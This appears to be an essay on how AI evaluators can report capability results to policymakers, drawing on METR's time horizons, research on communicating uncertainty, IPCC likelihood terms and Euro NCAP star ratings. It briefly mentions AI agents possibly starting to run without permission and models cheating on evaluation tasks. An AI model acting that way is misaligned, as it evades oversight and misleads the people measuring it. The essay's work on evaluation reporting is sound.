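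Showing several indicators works only if someone fixes the list in advance. Otherwise an official can wait for the results and choose the indicator that best supports the minister's position. A sensible list might include METR's time horizon, Epoch's index and a measure of success on real work, such as OpenAI's figures for its research agents. These will sometimes give conflicting results, and readers who see the conflict are less likely to treat any one of them as a gauge of AI in general.

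Reporting a second success rate is difficult. Because METR takes its 50% and 80% horizons from the same curve, a model that improves on the longest tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. A 99% horizon would need around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, and METR's whole January suite had 228. So many are needed because a model that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure, but only a 5% chance of completing 300. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

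METR numbers its test suites and keeps a dated list of changes, including its March 2026 correction. This is good practice, but people usually quote METR's figures without the version. A citation such as "12 hours (Time Horizon 1.1, corrected March 2026)" is clumsy, but it would help someone who remembers 14.5 hours see why the figures differ. Evaluators should also explain what caused a change, as METR did when it released its larger suite in January.

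An evaluation report can disclose its funding and any redactions in one line. A hostile legislator may use that disclosure against the report, but omitting it is worse, as Epoch found when contributors to FrontierMath learned about OpenAI's funding from someone else.

Manheim adds in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that a result should be tied to an action its readers can take, because information that changes nobody's decision has no value in the formal sense. The paper also lists several checklists for documenting tests, including BetterBench for technical benchmarks and STREAM for tests of dangerous misuse. These can help a specialist judge whether a test was sound, but someone still has to put the answers into terms a minister can use.

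### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Evaluators might leave out the interval for fear of looking incompetent. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531 to test whether communicating uncertainty reduces trust.

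In the first experiment, people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Each text gave a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. One group saw only that figure, a second also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third also read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

Across the four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. If trust follows a bell curve, the average reader who saw the range trusted the number about as much as someone at the 44th percentile of those who saw no uncertainty, and the average reader who saw the vague sentence trusted it about as much as someone at the 29th. The range barely changed trust in the people behind the number. On the BBC site, adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%"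 to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly less certain but had no detectable effect on trust.

The format can matter too. In the third experiment, readers saw that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" did not significantly reduce trust, but adding the same information as "±99,000" did. Giving the range without the central figure also significantly reduced trust. In a later experiment on migration, the ± format did not significantly reduce trust, so evaluators shouldn't rely too much on this difference. Writing only "an estimated 116,000" did not make the number seem any less certain.

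The top of that unemployment range is roughly 13 times the bottom, about the same ratio as in METR's interval of five to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR could therefore probably put even its widest intervals in the headline without losing much trust.

Readers may not understand how much uncertainty a range conveys. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled a range, people's sense of how uncertain the number was hardly changed. A minister may take "5 to 66 hours" as routine caution, much like "11 to 13 hours". Evaluators should therefore also explain in words what the range implies, for example that it is too wide to show whether the new model beats the last one. They should not replace the range with a general warning. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, a follow-up to the 2020 experiments, again found that such warnings lowered trust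 more than ranges did.

These results apply only partly to AI. The participants were members of the public reading about familiar statistics, and the experiments measured their trust, not their decisions. Few people have heard of METR, and some who have think it has an agenda. The migration experiment is encouraging about such distrust, because people with negative views of immigration trusted the figures less overall, but showing them the uncertainty didn't affect them differently from anyone else.

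Some readers will still react badly to results reported as a range. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, 25% to 49% of people in several studies took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite. In small focus groups about breast cancer screening, a confidence interval confused women in the less-educated groups and reduced their trust.

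The experiments also dealt with facts about the past and present. METR's estimate for an existing model has the same kind of uncertainty, but a forecast is uncertain in a different way. METR's January note gives an example from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, in which changing one poorly known setting can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. A briefing should put the measurement and the forecast in separate sentences, so that readers don't trust the forecast as much as the measurement.

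### What readers make of "very likely"

Evaluators often express uncertainty in words. METR has written that AI agents could "plausibly" start running without permission, which one official might read as a 5% chance and another as 50%.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science for governments, tried to solve this problem by defining its terms. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines seven terms for likelihood. "Virtually certain" means a probability of at least 99%, "very likely" at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, and "about as likely as not" 33% to 66%. The other three terms describe unlikely events and mirror the first three.

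Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understood an earlier version of this scale. They gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences, nearly all taken or adapted from an IPCC report, and asked what probability the writers had in mind. A quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70%. Some volunteers could look up the official definitions at any time, but this helped only slightly.

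Putting the numbers in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", worked better. The share of answers outside the intended range fell from 53% to 41%. The typical reading of "very unlikely" fell from 33% to 17%, which was still above the intended range of less than 10%.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a much larger study, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Everywhere, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and adding numbers helped. Budescu recommends always printing a numerical range beside the term, and setting the boundaries of each range to match how people ordinarily use the term. In Australian and British samples, these boundaries matched readers' interpretations about 40% of the time, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. The European Union's food safety agency, EFSA, notes in its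 *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* that researchers consistently criticise using the words alone.

This lesson probably transfers well to AI, because the confusion comes from ordinary words rather than anything specific to climate. An evaluator without a statistical basis for a probability can still give a rough range, such as "plausible (we would say 10% to 30%)". Budescu and colleagues found that readers gave narrower estimates when the printed range was narrower. This seems to conflict with the finding that people ignore the width of a range, but Budescu's volunteers had to answer in numbers, which may have made them notice the width.

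### Climate language and crash-test stars

The IPCC's system has a second scale, which rates confidence from "very low" to "very high". The rating depends on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree, and isn't a probability. Authors also have to provide a "traceable account" of how they got from the evidence to the conclusion. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that authors write down their own views before discussing them, because groups tend to converge on an opinion and become overconfident in it.

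The IPCC's practice of rating evidence and agreement separately would suit AI. Tests by METR and UK AISI support the finding that time horizons on software tasks are growing, and even critics of the method mostly accept the trend. METR's conclusion that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic comes from one team, whose members didn't fully agree, looking at one company. An IPCC-style report would give the two findings visibly different labels. It would also show how Anthropic's redactions limit what readers can check, since METR can't publish a full traceable account of evidence it had to remove.

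The IPCC's uncertainty language has problems besides the public's misreadings. *Confident, likely, or both?*, an analysis of three IPCC special reports, notes that critics have accused authors of applying the language inconsistently and that the differences between its scales remain unclear.

Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme founded in 1997, by contrast reduces each car's results to a rating of zero to five stars. Under its *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026), testers score a car out of 100 in each of four areas: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and safety after a crash. The full standard for five stars is at least 80 in every area, so an excellent score in one can't make up for a poor one elsewhere. However, a car can transfer up to five surplus points between some neighbouring areas.

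Euro NCAP's star ratings leave out much of the detail behind them. Carwow's *Euro NCAP ratings explained* lists a five-star car, the Leapmotor B05, that scored 66, 77, 92 and 89. It qualifies because Euro NCAP has lowered two thresholds for 2026 to give manufacturers time to adapt. Under the 2027 thresholds, the same scores would earn four stars. Euro NCAP also rounds scores down, so 79.879 counts as 79, and its rules do not provide for an uncertainty interval around the score.

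Euro NCAP can check its star ratings against real accidents. In *Developments in car crash safety*, Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues analysed 202,360 two-car crashes reported to the Swedish police, along with hospital records. The risk of a fatal injury was 40% lower (±16 percentage points) in five-star cars than in two-star cars, and the risk of a serious or fatal injury was 22% lower (±4). An earlier study, *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, cautions that the ratings may not match real injury risk as closely for individual car models.

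AI evaluators have no comparable record of how much harm each model does in use, so they couldn't check whether five-star models were any safer than two-star ones. A car buyer also has a fairly simple decision to make, whereas one AI rating would have to serve a hospital, a labour ministry and a cybersecurity agency. If the rating were about danger, evaluators would have to reverse the rule about the weakest area and base the rating on the model's most dangerous ability, since a model that is poor at most things could still be excellent at designing pathogens.

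Some of Euro NCAP's practices are still worth copying. It publishes its thresholds in advance and shows the separate scores behind each star rating. According to Euro NCAP's *How to read the stars*, ratings expire after six years, and ratings from different years are comparable only if the rules changed little. At the latest pace estimated by METR, time horizons would double 20 times in six years, so an AI rating would need to expire within months.

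The Renault Zoe's safety ratings show why it matters to record what changed between two results. Euro NCAP's *Renault Laguna’s Legacy Ruined as ZOE and Spring Debase Electric Car Safety* (2021) reported that the car earned five stars in 2013 and none in 2021. The tests had become much harder, but Which?'s *Popular small electric car gets zero stars* reports that Renault had also removed safety features. A buyer couldn't tell from the stars alone how much each change had lowered the rating.

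Euro NCAP lets a carmaker nominate its own car for a safety rating and pay for the tests. This arrangement would be more worrying in AI evaluation, because the crash-test protocol leaves testers relatively little discretion, while METR has to make judgements, such as how to count a model's cheating, that can change a result enormously.

### Two proposals from 2026

*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* proposes balancing common standards with local needs, testing AI systems throughout their lives, building a profession of qualified examiners, tailoring tests to each kind of organisation, and developing the tests through an efficient and open process. It appeared on the AI policy website of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, but gives its authors' views, not the OECD's official position.

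The roadmap's third step calls for ways to explain results to business users and the people AI affects. That's the right aim, but the roadmap doesn't propose a format or a way to test one. Evaluators should also protect companies' proprietary information under this step, but the roadmap doesn't specify what should happen when the public needs to see that information. The roadmap is more useful as a list of what governments might agree on than as a plan.

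Another proposal is for independent bodies, probably nonprofits, to run standard tests on every major model and publish the scores on the day of release. Developers would give the testers a near-final version at least a week beforehand. If a company wanted to use its own software tools in the tests, the testers would publish the resulting score beside the standard one. Companies, governments and donors would share the cost, and no company would have a seat on the board.

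Companies' scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, but Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of them, and OpenAI has reported results on 477 since o3-mini. A model that scores 80% on 477 tasks could score anywhere from 76% to 81% on all 500, depending on how it does on the other 23. Companies have also changed the tools they give models and the number of attempts they average, sometimes from one release to the next.

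A week is too short for some of the most informative tests, though. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon, and longer tasks will take more time. The proposal also lets developers say which tests they want, so a company could leave out tests its model does badly on unless the testers required them. Standard tests make scores comparable but not necessarily valid. If every company's model took the same narrow test under the same conditions, the ranking would look more authoritative than it should.

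AI companies may see little reason to join a third-party evaluation scheme. Carmakers at first attacked Euro NCAP, claiming that its tests were too severe for any car to earn top marks, but a Volvo earned them five months later. Good ratings sell cars, and AI companies might respond to a similar incentive if governments refused to buy models without independent scores.

### Rewriting one sentence

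Suppose a minister's draft speech contains the sentence "AI can now do 16 hours of work", which someone has taken from METR's chart. A two-sentence briefing note could replace it:

In May 2026, the nonprofit METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had at least a 50% chance of completing self-contained software tasks that take a skilled newcomer 16 hours. METR had too few longer tasks to give a precise figure. The model would be dependable only on much shorter tasks, and the result covers only work that a computer can score.

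The note names one model because "AI" could mean any system. "Can" becomes "an even chance or better", which gives the success rate without the jargon of a 50% time horizon. "Work" becomes "self-contained software tasks", and "take a skilled newcomer" makes clear that the 16 hours are a person's time, not the model's. "Now" becomes a date because the figure is soon outdated. If it doubles every 3.6 months, a figure from May would be almost four times too low by December.

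The second sentence addresses the two mistakes most likely to affect policy, which are relying on the model for important work and assuming it can do other jobs equally well. The note omits the doubling time because the original sentence was about what AI can do, not how fast it is improving.

An official with room for a table can include more:

| | Claude Mythos Preview (early version) |
|---|---|
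| Result | Even odds or better on software tasks that take a skilled newcomer 16 hours; readings above that are unreliable |
| At 80% success | Much shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6, just over 1 hour, compared with 12 hours (95% interval 5 to 66) at 50% |
| Other evidence | OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person 2 to 4 hours (October 2026) |
| Source | METR, Time Horizon 1.1, 8 May 2026; METR takes no payment from AI companies but gets free use of their models |

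The first line puts the test's limit next to the number. The second uses a slightly older model because METR could measure it better, and notes this so that readers don't mistake one model's figures for another's. The third gives a result from real work that suggests a much shorter horizon, which should make readers ask why. The last line lets readers check whether METR has since corrected the figure. The official should also ask METR whether Anthropic could remove anything before publication, and include the answer.

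### Will anyone read it?

The briefing note is about eight times as long as the sentence it replaces. A speechwriter may well cut it, and a newspaper certainly will. The experiments on trust don't answer this objection, because they studied people who had already read the text and didn't measure how many readers a longer version would lose.

Reaching more policymakers is useful only if what they learn is true. A labour minister who believes that AI can do any two-day job may be worse prepared than one who has never heard of METR. But evaluators can also be too cautious. If a report has so many qualifications that nobody opens it, officials are left to guess. Manheim points out that policymakers commonly act with no evidence at all, and that even a flawed evaluation is better than none.

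Evaluators can avoid much of the conflict between brevity and accuracy by writing the short version themselves. The *International AI Safety Report* did this in one sentence, stating that coding agents can reliably complete some tasks of around half an hour. That sentence is short enough for a speech, and evaluators can provide the table and the full study for advisers who need them. The most important caveats should be in the sentence itself or inside the image of a chart, so that a screenshot includes them.

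If a report has room for only one caveat besides the type of task, it should probably be the success rate rather than the interval. Opus 4.6's headline figure is 12 hours at 50% success. The bottom of the interval is less than half that, but requiring 80% success cuts the figure to about a tenth. Readers also seem to pay little attention to an interval's width, but most people understand the difference between a tool that works half the time and one that works four times out of five.
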